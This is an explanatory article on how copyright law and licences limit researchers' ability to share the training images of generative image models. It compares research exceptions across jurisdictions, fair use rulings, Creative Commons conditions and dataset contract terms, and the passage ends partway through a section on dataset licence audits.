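# Copyright limits on sharing the training data of generative image models, and what researchers can publish

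## What image models learn from, and what copyright covers

Generative image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E, learn from a large set of example images to produce new pictures, usually from a text prompt. The example images, normally paired with captions, make up the model's training set, and most of them are under copyright. Copyright gives the owner separate control over copying a picture and distributing copies to others. A researcher may have a legal basis for copying pictures to train a model but not for sharing them. So some papers describe a model in detail but don't include its training images, and readers who want to rerun the experiment or inspect the data have to use substitutes.

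### How the training works

Many current generators learn by a method called diffusion, which needs images paired with captions. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright at each stage of building a generative system, describes the training as two passes. In the first, software adds random noise to an image in small steps until it looks like static. In the second, a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, learns to remove the noise, with the caption as a guide. The software measures how far the cleaned-up image is from the original and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds over many images, the network can start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture.

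Stable Diffusion and many later models do this on latents instead of pixels. A latent is a compressed numerical form of an image, from which a decoder can rebuild a close copy. A Microsoft team sets out a recent version of the arithmetic in *Mage-Flow* (2026), its report on a text-to-image model with 4 billion weights. The team's compressor divides each side of the image by 16 and keeps 128 numbers for every remaining position, so a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks from about 3.1 million numbers to about 520,000. Write z for the latent, ε for a block of random noise of the same size, and t for a value between 0 and 1. Each training step mixes the two:

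z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

The network receives this mixture, t and the caption, and estimates z − ε, the difference between image and noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. Researchers call this variant rectified flow, and it is closely related to diffusion. Since z appears in both the mixture and the target, every training step requires the image or its latent, so someone who has only the captions cannot repeat the training.

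### Why the sets are so large, and why they come from the web

Image collections used to be much smaller. Lee and colleagues give 60,000 images for CIFAR-10, long a standard test set, and 15 million for ImageNet, a harder one. LAION-5B, the best-known collection for training image generators, lists 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Recent training sets are larger than ImageNet but smaller than LAION-5B. The Microsoft team filtered roughly 10 billion raw pairs down to about 1.3 billion. The training set for *Lens* (2026), another text-to-image model, has about 800 million images. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) combines about 326 million pairs from the web with 48 million images that another model generated.

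The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a pre-publication report on AI training, gives the main reason for this growth. Unless computing power is the bottleneck, more training data usually makes a model better at predicting new examples. Variety also matters, so a model trained mostly on landscapes will probably do worse on posters, cartoons or quilt designs.

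How much data a good model needs is less settled. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues trained a family of models on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, less than 3% of the number in the LAION set they compared it with. Their largest model matched a version of Stable Diffusion 2, an established model of the time, in human ratings, but it also had a bigger network. Models of that quality may therefore not need billions of images. But 70 million is still far more than any laboratory could photograph itself or license individually.

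The web supplies pictures in large numbers, and many web pages attach a short description, called alt text, to each one. A program can collect the picture and its description together. OpenAI built the training set for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in roughly this way. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the developers searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, took up to 20,000 pairs per query, and ended with about 400 million pairs.

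Much of this text describes its image poorly. Gokaslan and colleagues show a LAION image whose alt text reads like a shop listing for a voile window curtain, while a captioning model describes a living room with a white couch. Many developers now have a model write new captions for the whole collection, though they still need the pictures themselves. Generated captions let them use pictures that never had a caption. For example, only about 31% of the Creative Commons images in *CommonCanvas* came with any alt text.

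Lee and colleagues point out that developers have no efficient way to know everything in a set of billions of images, and that the web often lacks good records of where an image came from. A researcher who wants to ask permission may therefore be unable to find out whom to ask.

### What copyright protects

A photographer does not have to register or mark a picture to own the copyright. Protection begins when someone fixes an original work in a lasting form, which for a photograph is the moment it is taken, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Photographers Should Know about Copyright*. The Office's companion page, *What Visual and Graphic Artists Should Know about Copyright*, applies the same rule to paintings, illustrations and digital art, though very simple works, such as a stylised word logo, may not be protected. Posting a picture online does not give up the copyright, and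 people need permission to use someone else's photo from the internet, according to a leaflet on photographs (U.S. Copyright Office, 2019). AI developers often describe their data as "publicly available", which means only that they could access it.

The copyright owner holds several exclusive rights, and two matter most here. Reproduction is making a copy, on paper or on a disk. Distribution is passing copies to the public, which Lee and colleagues sum up as "giving a stranger a copy". A laboratory that duplicates a file a hundred times on its own machines has reproduced it but not distributed it. A person who owns a print of a photograph can sell that print, as the 2019 leaflet notes, but has no right to distribute copies of it.

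Under US law, as Lee and colleagues read the cases, uploading a file does not infringe the distribution right until somebody downloads it. EU law gives copyright owners a separate right over making a work available to the public, which covers the upload itself. The difference is small for a laboratory that wants to share a dataset, because it uploads the files so that people will download them.

Someone who does not own the copyright in a picture needs another legal ground for each act, such as copying or sharing it. A licence is the owner's permission, usually with conditions. An exception is a legal rule that allows a stated kind of use without permission. Fair use is the US defence under which a court weighs four factors to decide whether a particular unlicensed use is lawful. Any of these may allow copying a picture but not sharing it.

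### One photograph, from camera to replication request

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a harbour and the picture ends up in a training set.

1. She posts it on her website. The upload puts a copy on a server, and visitors receive copies from there. She owns the copyright, so she may do both.

2. A laboratory downloads the picture. That makes a copy, and more follow as the staff move the file between disks, convert its format, resize it and sort it into filtered subsets. The Copyright Office concludes that these steps clearly involve the reproduction right. While the files stay inside the laboratory, nobody has passed the picture on.

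3. The laboratory trains a model. It copies the dataset to fast storage and loads the images into working memory in batches. The copies in memory may be too brief to count; one US appeals court took that view of data that sat in a buffer for only a second or two. Little hangs on this, given the longer-lived copies on disk. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the copying.

4. The laboratory publishes a paper and puts the weights online. Whether this passes on the photograph depends on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training image almost exactly. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training data. In such a case, the Copyright Office finds a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also copies the portrait. If the model has kept nothing recognisable of the harbour picture, the weights are not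 a copy of it.

5. A group at another university wants to check the paper and asks for the training set. If the laboratory sends the files, the second group has a new copy and the laboratory has given the photograph to a stranger. Until now, leaving memorised weights aside, only the photographer had done that.

The laboratory's legal basis for copying in steps 2 and 3 does not automatically cover step 5. Lee and colleagues stress that the fair use analysis changes from one stage of the chain to another, and a research exception may likewise allow a laboratory to study a work but not to release it. The laboratory could send the picture's web address instead. The second group would then make its own copy from the photographer's site, if the picture was still there, and would rely on its own legal basis for doing so.

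### What a researcher can publish instead

How much the missing pictures matter depends on whether the second group wants to reproduce the result exactly or replicate it. Exact reproduction means running the same code on the same data to see whether the published result appears again. Strictly, it also requires the same network design, settings and starting value for the random choices made in training. Replication means following the same method on comparable data. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the original model exactly, but other researchers have replicated it many times, mostly on LAION data.

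A successful replication is good evidence that a method works on more than one collection. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the published claim may be wrong or the two sets of pictures may differ in some way that affects the result. Replication is also expensive if every group has to build its own set. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues cut 2.9 billion raw pairs down to an open dataset of 103.8 million, and in *MONET* (2026) they name the cost and complexity of that work as an obstacle to reproducible research.

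A researcher who has trained an image model could publish any of the following:

- The images. Gokaslan and colleagues could do this because they had chosen pictures with licences that allow it. Of all the items here, only this one directly supplies the data for exact reproduction.
- Links to the images, usually with captions, as in the LAION datasets. Other groups can download the pictures for themselves, but some addresses will have stopped working.
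- Captions without images. Gokaslan and colleagues left pictures out of their training set if the licence ruled out adapted versions, and released only machine-written captions for them.
- Numbers derived from the images. These include latents, quality scores and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture's content. Aubin and colleagues supply embeddings with every image in their set.
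- The model's weights. Other people can then run and test the model, as they can with Mage-Flow, without receiving the training set.
- Generated samples, meaning pictures that the trained model produced. The 48 million generated images in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* show that developers already train new models partly on such output.
- A written description of the data. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) contains a general one: web-scale, licensed and synthetic sources, covering photographs, illustrations, design assets and interface mock-ups. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) gives more to work with, including numerical cut-offs. Its developers kept only images with more than 1,024² pixels and at least 0.15 bytes of file size per pixel, and then dropped any that scored below 60 on one automatic rating of aesthetics or below 4.0 on another of image quality. Another group can apply those cut-offs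 to its own pictures.

Many releases combine several of these, and the word "open" doesn't reliably indicate which ones. Lee and colleagues note that people often call a model open-source when its developers have published the weights but no information about the training data. Researchers sometimes call such models "semi-closed". Anyone can download one and test how it behaves, but they can't look up whether a particular photograph was in the training set because there is no published list.

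## What research exceptions let scientists copy and pass on

Many countries let scientists copy pictures such as the harbour photograph fairly freely, but their rules on sharing those copies differ much more. Germany and Singapore let a researcher send copies to collaborators and to people who check the results. UK law forbids sharing copies unless the copyright owner agrees. Japan's rule is broad enough to cover supplying a whole dataset to other developers. In the United States, whether a researcher can share copies depends on fair use.

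### The European Union

The main EU rules on text and data mining (TDM) are Articles 3 and 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Each member state must write a directive's rules into its own law, so in practice researchers rely on the national version.

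Article 3, the research exception, lets universities, research institutes, and heritage institutions such as libraries and museums copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. A research institute qualifies if it is non-profit, reinvests all its profits in research or has a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that lawful access includes access through subscriptions or open licences and to anything freely available online, such as a photograph on a public website. Rights holders cannot opt out of Article 3 or override it by contract.

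Anyone, including companies, may use Article 4 for any purpose, but rights holders can opt out of it, and users may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. A researcher without an institution has to use Article 4. ALLEA, the European federation of academies of sciences, objects to this in its *Statement on the Importance of the Text and Data Mining Exception* (2026) and asks EU lawmakers to open Article 3 to anyone who does genuine scientific research.

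Article 3 has a more generous storage rule, which lets researchers keep their copies, with appropriate security, for further research and for verifying results. According to Wolters Kluwer, the reason is that empirical science generally needs its data to remain available for corroboration. If a critic challenges a paper three years after publication, the laboratory can still have the images and rerun the training.

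Article 3, however, does not let researchers pass their copies on to a critic, because its exception covers only the right of reproduction and not the separate right of making works available to the public. The directive's recitals leave peer review and joint research to Article 5(3)(a) of the 2001 copyright directive, which lets member states choose whether to allow non-commercial research uses. Whether a European laboratory may send its images to a referee therefore depends on the country.

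### Germany's limited circle

Germany has chosen to allow some sharing. Section 60d of its Copyright Act lets research organisations, heritage institutions and individual non-commercial researchers copy works for scientific mining. Under subsection (4), in the official English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice, those who pursue non-commercial purposes may make the copies available to:

- "a specifically delimited circle of persons for their joint scientific research", and
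- "individual third persons for the purpose of monitoring the quality of the scientific research".

Access to the shared copies must end as soon as the joint research or the quality check is over. Research organisations and heritage institutions may keep their own copies for as long as the research or the checking needs them, but the storage rule does not list individual researchers. The Act exempts copies made for scientific mining from payment to authors, but the exemption refers only to the copying in subsection (1). The wording therefore suggests that a laboratory that shares images under subsection (4) owes authors equitable remuneration, which only a collecting society can claim.

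Stieper (2025) reads the subsection's permission to share narrowly in *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Text- und Data-Mining, insbesondere für das KI-Training*, a legal opinion for the German Library Association on mining library holdings. The legislature wanted closed research groups to work together effectively and reviewers to examine results before publication, meaning before or immediately after the research ends. In his view, a library that has built a corpus for its own research may not offer it to the wider scientific community, even for follow-up research. He is writing about texts, but the same subsection governs images.

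If the group that asked for the harbour photograph is a partner in the same project, the laboratory may share the picture with it while the project lasts. A referee may see the picture during the review. A group that reads the paper two years later and wants to rerun the training is a harder case. It could argue that it is monitoring the quality of the research, and section 60d(4) sets no date by which a check must begin, but Stieper's account of the subsection's purpose weighs against that argument. The subsection does not help a group that wants the pictures to train a better model of its own.

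Stieper also argues that an institution may not copy works simply to stock a dataset for other people's future research. The Hamburg Regional Court took a broader view in Kneschke v. LAION in September 2024, when it applied section 60d to the copying behind a training dataset, according to Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* Stieper replies that Article 3 covers copies made to "carry out" mining, so whoever makes the copies must be pursuing a specific mining project. He accepts, however, that a library may prepare a corpus for a particular university project, and recommends a contract that sets the purpose, extent and duration of the use.

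Researchers may have a second way to share images that they lack for most texts. Section 60c of the Act, a general exception for non-commercial research, lets a researcher share up to 15% of a work with a delimited circle of people for their personal research. Stieper notes that the 15% limit makes the section nearly useless for a corpus of books, but subsection (3) lets researchers share whole illustrations. The recipients don't have to be working on a joint project. It is unclear whether a court would accept this for millions of photographs from the web. Even if it did, researchers couldn't put the images on a public download page, because the circle of recipients must be delimited.

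### Whether training counts as mining

These rules apply to training an image model only if training counts as mining. According to Stieper, most German legal scholars who have written on the question think it does, and the federal government agrees. The main opponents, Dornis and Stober, argue that classic mining extracts information, while generative training exploits the creative content of works to make competing products. They add that the legislature could not have foreseen generative models when it wrote the exceptions.

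Stieper sides with the majority because machine learning looks for statistical patterns and correlations in its training data, and the legal definition includes both. He rejects Dornis and Stober's further claim that only information about meaning counts, since literary scholars have long mined sentence structure, for example to work out who wrote an anonymous text. He is less comfortable that a generative model uses the patterns it finds to produce new content rather than reporting them. On memorisation, he says the exception does not cover storing protected parts of the training data in a model so that it can reproduce them on request.

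The Court of Justice of the European Union is now considering the question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and the Budapest court asked the EU court about both training and chatbot answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's special right covers.

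In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) answers the training questions for completeness, although they are hypothetical. He thinks the Article 4 exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. He cautions that some of his answers are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

Szpunar first finds that training involves reproduction. He then reads the mining exception by its text, context and purpose, and finds that it covers those copies. Finally, he concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. This international rule limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice its owner. On his reading, developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*), and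 they must respect opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow such advice. It concerns news articles and language models, but Articles 3 and 4 share a definition of mining that covers any digital data. If the Court adopts Szpunar's reading, it should therefore also apply to a university that trains an image model. Such a ruling would make copying for training legally safer across the EU, but it would not help the university share the images, because none of the Hungarian court's questions is about passing on a training set.

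The reasoning has critics. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a doctrinal analysis of the same case, argues that the three-step test rules out applying the mining exception to generative uses, partly because a model's output can replace the original works. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. If he is right, an opt-out may be worth less to a rights holder in practice than it appears.

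### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan

The UK exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis for non-commercial research. The copy must acknowledge the source unless this is impractical, and a contract cannot remove the permission. Anyone who transfers the copy to another person without the copyright owner's authorisation infringes copyright, even if the recipient is a collaborator or a referee. A second British group with lawful access can make its own copies under section 29A, but the first group cannot send it copies without authorisation. British courts have had little occasion to test the section on image models, and the best-known case, Getty v. Stability AI, centred on a model's weights.

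Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows more sharing than German law. Section 244 lets anyone with lawful access, including companies, copy works for "computational data analysis", and the Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. The person who made a copy may supply it to someone else only to verify the results of the analysis or for collaborative research related to its purpose. Unlike Germany's section 60d(4), section 244 does not require the recipient's access to end when the check is finished, and it does not limit sharing to non-commercial projects. The group that wants to rerun the harbour laboratory's experiment could therefore receive the photograph, but could not use it for an unrelated project.

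Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work "in any way", to the extent necessary, if nobody means to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses. The Act lists data analysis as an example. The permission isn't limited to copying, to researchers or to non-commercial projects. As worded, it lets a laboratory supply images to another developer for training, even if the two have no joint project and the recipient doesn't intend to check the laboratory's results.

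Two limits remain in Japan. First, the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees the Act, gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, so a laboratory should not expect to pass on a stock agency's commercial training set. Second, the purpose test makes an open gallery risky, because it lets visitors browse the harbour photograph and enjoy it as a work. An archive for registered developers is easier to defend.

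Japan's exception does not cover copies made in other countries either. Courts apply the copyright law of the country for which someone claims protection. Stieper describes this principle as undisputed among German lawyers, and the parties cannot change it by agreement. A researcher in London who downloads a Japanese archive makes a copy in the UK and needs a legal basis for it under UK law.

### The United States

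US copyright law has no exception for data mining, so researchers rely on fair use. Its four factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The Copyright Act lists research as a possible fair purpose, but a research use is not automatically fair. The factors can lead to different results for training on a picture and for publishing the file.

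In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the original works. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" in Bartz v. Anthropic, and Judge Vince Chhabria found its purpose highly transformative in Kadrey v. Meta. In its 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office treats fair use as a matter of degree. It considers non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model's output does not reproduce the works. It considers copying unlikely to be fair when commercial developers copy large collections, especially from illegal sources, to produce content that competes with the originals.

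A laboratory that publishes the files can argue that it offers them as scientific evidence, while the photographer offered them as pictures. The argument has some merit, and the laboratory makes no money, but recipients still get the same photograph in the same form. In Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), a federal appeals court accepted that a non-profit's free lending of digital books was non-commercial but still ruled that it was not fair use, because the copies served the same purpose as the originals.

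**Nature of the work.** Photographs and illustrations are usually creative, which counts somewhat against both acts. Courts rarely give this factor much weight.

Fair use also depends on the amount copied, and training and publishing both use whole images. Judges tolerate complete copying when the purpose requires it, but they also look at how much the public can then see. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), Google had scanned entire books but showed readers only short snippets, whereas a public image archive shows each image in full. Small thumbnails would be safer, since a search engine won on fair use for low-resolution copies in Kelly v. Arriba Soft (2003), but they are a poor substitute if the model trained on larger images.

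**Market effect.** The California judges disagreed most sharply on this factor. Chhabria thought that a flood of generated works could dilute the market for human ones and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta still won his case because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of dilution. Alsup compared the same worry to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates competition for authors. The Copyright Office agrees with Chhabria about dilution and also counts lost licensing fees as market harm.

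The question of publishing the files does not depend on that dispute. Once they are published, anyone could take the harbour photograph from the archive without paying, and developers could take the whole collection without licensing it. The laboratory could reply that few people would search a research archive of several million files for a picture to hang on the wall. That is a fair argument about individual sales, but a much weaker one about the market in training data.

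In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal research service. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the decision does not settle whether fair use covers training image generators.

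The suits over image models have taken longer. In Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists is suing several companies over Stable Diffusion and related products. Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed in August 2024, but he was ruling on whether the complaint was adequate and did not decide fair use. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over its training and its images of their characters, and Midjourney pleaded fair use in its answer. Neither suit is about a researcher who publishes a training set.

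A ruling that training is fair use would not give researchers a right to redistribute the images. Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, and noted that there was no evidence it had shared the digital copies outside the company. He refused to extend fair use to the pirated books it kept in a permanent library. Meta had downloaded books over a network whose users also upload to each other. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training but left open the authors' separate claim that it had distributed their books while downloading them.

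Copying and sharing also carry different financial risks. If an owner registered a work in time, a US court can award at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of loss, or $750 million for a million photographs. The Act requires courts to waive these awards for staff of non-profit educational institutions who reasonably believed that their use was fair, but only where they infringed by reproducing the work. The waiver does not mention distribution, so it may not protect a university that posts the files.

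Sending the images to one colleague for a check is easier to defend, because the audience is tiny, the purpose is narrow, and the colleague probably wouldn't have bought the images otherwise. But no US statute guarantees that this is legal, as Singapore's does, so the university's lawyers have to estimate what a court would decide.

### The case for and against a right to share

Rights holders object to wide exceptions even for copying. One objection is Dornis and Stober's argument about competing products. The press publishers in Szpunar's case make another, that AI summaries built on their articles may replace those articles and reduce the publishers' revenue. When copies are shared, rights holders can also lose control of them. A photographer can put an opt-out on her own website, but it may not be included with a copy in somebody else's archive, and a company that found the archive could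 claim to have seen no opt-out. Commercial developers can also benefit from research datasets, as Stability AI did when it used LAION's to train Stable Diffusion, so photographers have reason to worry that files released for science will be used commercially.

Researchers reply that the present rules partly defeat their own purpose. Article 3 lets a laboratory keep images so that someone can verify its results, but it gives outside verifiers no way to get them, so the laboratory is left to check its own work. This seems the strongest argument for a right to share, but it supports only a limited right, because a verifier needs the files to run a particular test, not to republish them.

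ALLEA is campaigning for lawmakers to keep Article 3 and let more people use it, but it doesn't ask for a right to pass copies on. It also insists that scientific mining is distinct from training generative models. That distinction may protect historians and medical researchers from a backlash against AI companies, but it could leave scientists who study image generators outside the exception ALLEA is defending.

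*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that restrictions on data mining reduce countries' economic growth, and supports the EU opt-out as a compromise. Biga points out that creators keep their rights over what a trained model produces, so the law can protect them at that stage. This is a reasonable argument about copying for training, but rights over a model's output don't help a photographer whose original files are already on a public server.

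A rule like Singapore's would address many of the concerns of both researchers and rights holders. It lets researchers share the images with someone who wants to check a result, and forbids the recipient to use them for anything else. Enforcement would still be difficult with millions of files, and rights holders could fairly ask who monitors the recipients.

### The rules compared

| Legal system | May a researcher copy the images? | May the researcher give them to others? |
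|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Yes, for scientific mining by research and heritage institutions with lawful access. Whether this includes generative training awaits a ruling; Szpunar's reading of the shared definition suggests that it does. | Article 3 gives no right to do so. National law may allow limited sharing. |
| EU, Article 4 | Yes, for anyone with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out. The same question about training applies. | Article 4 gives no right to do so. |
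| Germany, section 60d | Yes, on the same basis as Article 3, and individual non-commercial researchers also qualify. | Yes, to a delimited circle for joint research and to individuals who check its quality, until that work ends. No public release. |
| UK, section 29A | Yes, for non-commercial computational analysis with lawful access. | No, unless the copyright owner agrees. |
| Singapore, section 244 | Yes, including for commercial purposes, with lawful access. | Yes, for verification or related collaborative research. No general release. |
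| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes, for data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests. | Probably yes, if the recipients also use the images only for data analysis. An open gallery is risky. |
| US, fair use | Often, especially for non-commercial research, but courts decide case by case. | Uncertain for a private check. Probably not for a public release of full-size images. |

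## Licences on images and terms on datasets

Where the law gives researchers no right to share images, the copyright owner can still permit it with a licence. Each image in a dataset has its own licence from its copyright owner, or no licence at all. The people who compile the dataset separately license their own contribution, such as the labels they wrote. Their licence gives nobody any rights in the images unless the copyright owners of the images agreed to it. Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the best-known open licences, tells people not to license material they neither own nor have authority to license.

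COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs on which researchers train and test vision models, has separate terms for its annotations and its images. The annotations have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. According to the terms quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the COCO Consortium does not own the copyright in the images, and users must follow Flickr's terms. Each photograph also has a licence field. One picture in a preview on Hugging Face, for example, is under an Attribution-ShareAlike licence.

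*Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) quotes a count that Micah Elizabeth Scott posted on GitHub. Of the 123,403 photographs in COCO's 2017 unlabelled set, only 6,614, about 5%, were free of licence conditions. The rest required attribution, and some also ruled out commercial use or adaptations.

LAION publishes web addresses and captions but no pictures, so an open licence on its release covers only the list. V3Det, another set of mostly Flickr images, also offers only the images' addresses, and its notice on Hugging Face puts the annotations under CC BY 4.0 and disclaims ownership of the images. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points out that the ODC-By licence on several large web text corpora likewise does not extend to the individual documents. It uses the term "licence laundering" for redistributing a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, usually by someone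 other than the owner.

### Republishing a million Creative Commons images

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a million photographs that carry Creative Commons licences, including the harbour picture. These licences apply only to uses that need copyright permission. Creative Commons (2025) accepts that the law often permits AI training without permission, so the conditions have limited effect on training but matter much more when someone republishes the pictures. According to its primer on training data, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms take effect when somebody publicly shares a work or an adaptation, while the non-commercial term covers every use that needs permission.

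All six Creative Commons licences require attribution. Version 4.0 lets people give credit in any reasonable way that suits the medium, including through a link to a page with the details, so the laboratory can publish a table with one row per image instead of printing a name under every picture. *VistaHop* (2026), a test set for models that search for visual information, describes a suitable record: the source page, the creator where known, the licence with its version and link, the required credit, and any changes to the file. According to Scott, COCO's records fall short of this because they link to the image file on Flickr's servers and not to the photographer.

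Some proposals would let developers of trained models credit a whole dataset at once, which is easier than crediting each image. The Creative Commons primer suggests that a developer could link to the dataset's source. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a draft of CC Signals, a newer system for stating how AI developers may use a work, would accept a citation of the training dataset. Someone who shares the photographs themselves still needs to credit them individually. Merging datasets also increases the number of sources to credit. *StructDamage* (2026), which combines collections of photographs of cracks and other structural damage, asks users to cite both the new paper and the original sources.

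A non-commercial licence lets the laboratory put the harbour photograph in a free archive. But the restriction still applies to anyone who downloads the picture, so a company that wants it for a product needs another legal basis. If the laboratory lists non-commercial images separately, companies can leave them out.

A no-derivatives licence allows people to share exact copies but not adaptations. Developers routinely resize and crop their training images, which may count as adaptation. Resizing is probably safe. Wikimedia Commons' *Same work* explains that under US law a change of format is unlikely to create a separate work unless it involves expressive choices. Cropping is less clear. On a cc-licenses mailing list (2007), one participant argued that neither cropping nor scaling changes a picture enough to make an adaptation, while a photographer replied that a resized file was, to a layperson,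 anything but the original format. An automatic crop to the central square involves no artistic choice, which favours a laboratory that wants to share the cropped images. The laboratory could avoid the question by publishing the original files with a script that crops them.

Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work* notes that since version 4.0, even no-derivatives licences let people make adaptations, provided they do not share them. Many older Flickr photographs have version 2.0 licences, whose no-derivatives terms do not give that permission.

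Two recent projects show how researchers handle this condition:

- Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, ran 100 COCO photographs through six commercial image models. Hill published the results for the 71 photographs whose licences allow derivatives. For the other 29, Hill withheld the output images and released only the measurements.
- *EyeVQA* (2026), a test set of eye scans, includes the images where the source has a CC BY or CC BY-SA licence. For sources under CC BY-NC-ND it gives only metadata and a script that matches its questions to the official downloads. That licence would allow free distribution of exact copies, but the project standardises its images first, and the changed files might count as adaptations.

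Under a share-alike licence, anyone who publishes an adaptation must use the same or a compatible licence. Placing an unchanged photograph beside others does not make the whole collection an adaptation, so the laboratory would not have to relicense the other images. But a collage of a BY-SA photograph and a BY-NC-SA one cannot satisfy both licences, because the first requires that others be allowed to use the collage commercially and the second forbids it. *StructDamage* has sources of both kinds, and it can include both as long as each image keeps its own licence.

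Some compilers prefer a single rule for the whole collection. *Attend to Anything* (2026) pools datasets that record where people look in images and videos, and releases them all for research only, to comply with its strictest sources. This is simple for users, but it is stricter than some owners wanted, since several of the sources are under CC BY 4.0. That licence also forbids anyone who shares the work from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it. A research-only rule is therefore safer if it covers the compilers' own work and leaves the CC BY material under its original licence.

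A photographer cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence for people who already have the picture and follow the licence terms, but she can stop offering the picture under that licence. The laboratory should therefore record when it checked each licence. *VistaHop* treats the licence status as a record of one point in time and recommends checking again before redistribution.

### Limits set by contract

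Unlike a Creative Commons licence, a contract can bind the people who accept it even where copyright law would leave them free to act.

ImageNet's access terms limit the database to non-commercial research and education. Researchers may give colleagues access only if the colleagues first accept the same terms. The agreement for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, prohibits redistribution, so Hill could not publish the 50 portraits used in the same experiment. Hill instead listed each portrait's identifier and a code that others can use to confirm they have downloaded the same file. *EyeVQA* does the same for medical archives that require signed access agreements and for data from Kaggle competitions.

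Researchers who buy pictures from a stock agency usually cannot share them, because a standard licence lets the buyer use a photograph in a publication or design but not distribute the file. Getty Images' standard agreement also excludes machine learning, so a laboratory would have to negotiate separate rights both to train on the pictures and to share them.

Website terms can restrict collection even when the creator has chosen an open licence. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, whatever licence the uploader has chosen.

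Such terms are common on image sites too. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. They read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in an English-language sample. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites that prohibit scraping (automated downloading), and 33% from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. These figures are approximate because many addresses lead to a hosting company whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the picture.

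The reach of these contracts is disputed. Someone who downloads CelebA from an unauthorised copy may never have agreed to its terms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same doubt about OpenAI's terms, which may not bind people who received its models' output from someone else. Dataset makers who don't own the photographs also can't sue someone outside the contract for infringing the copyright in them, though the photographers can.

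Courts may refuse to enforce some terms. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that copyright law overrode the social network's attempt to stop others from copying its users' public posts. The EU and UK research exceptions also override contracts, but only for the copying that the exceptions cover.

### How often licences are missing or wrong

Researchers who want to republish images need to know which licence applies, and dataset labels are a poor guide. Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections used to fine-tune language models. They gathered licence statements from papers and hosting sites, then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data and not only to the accompanying code. They classified datasets with several licences by the strictest terms.

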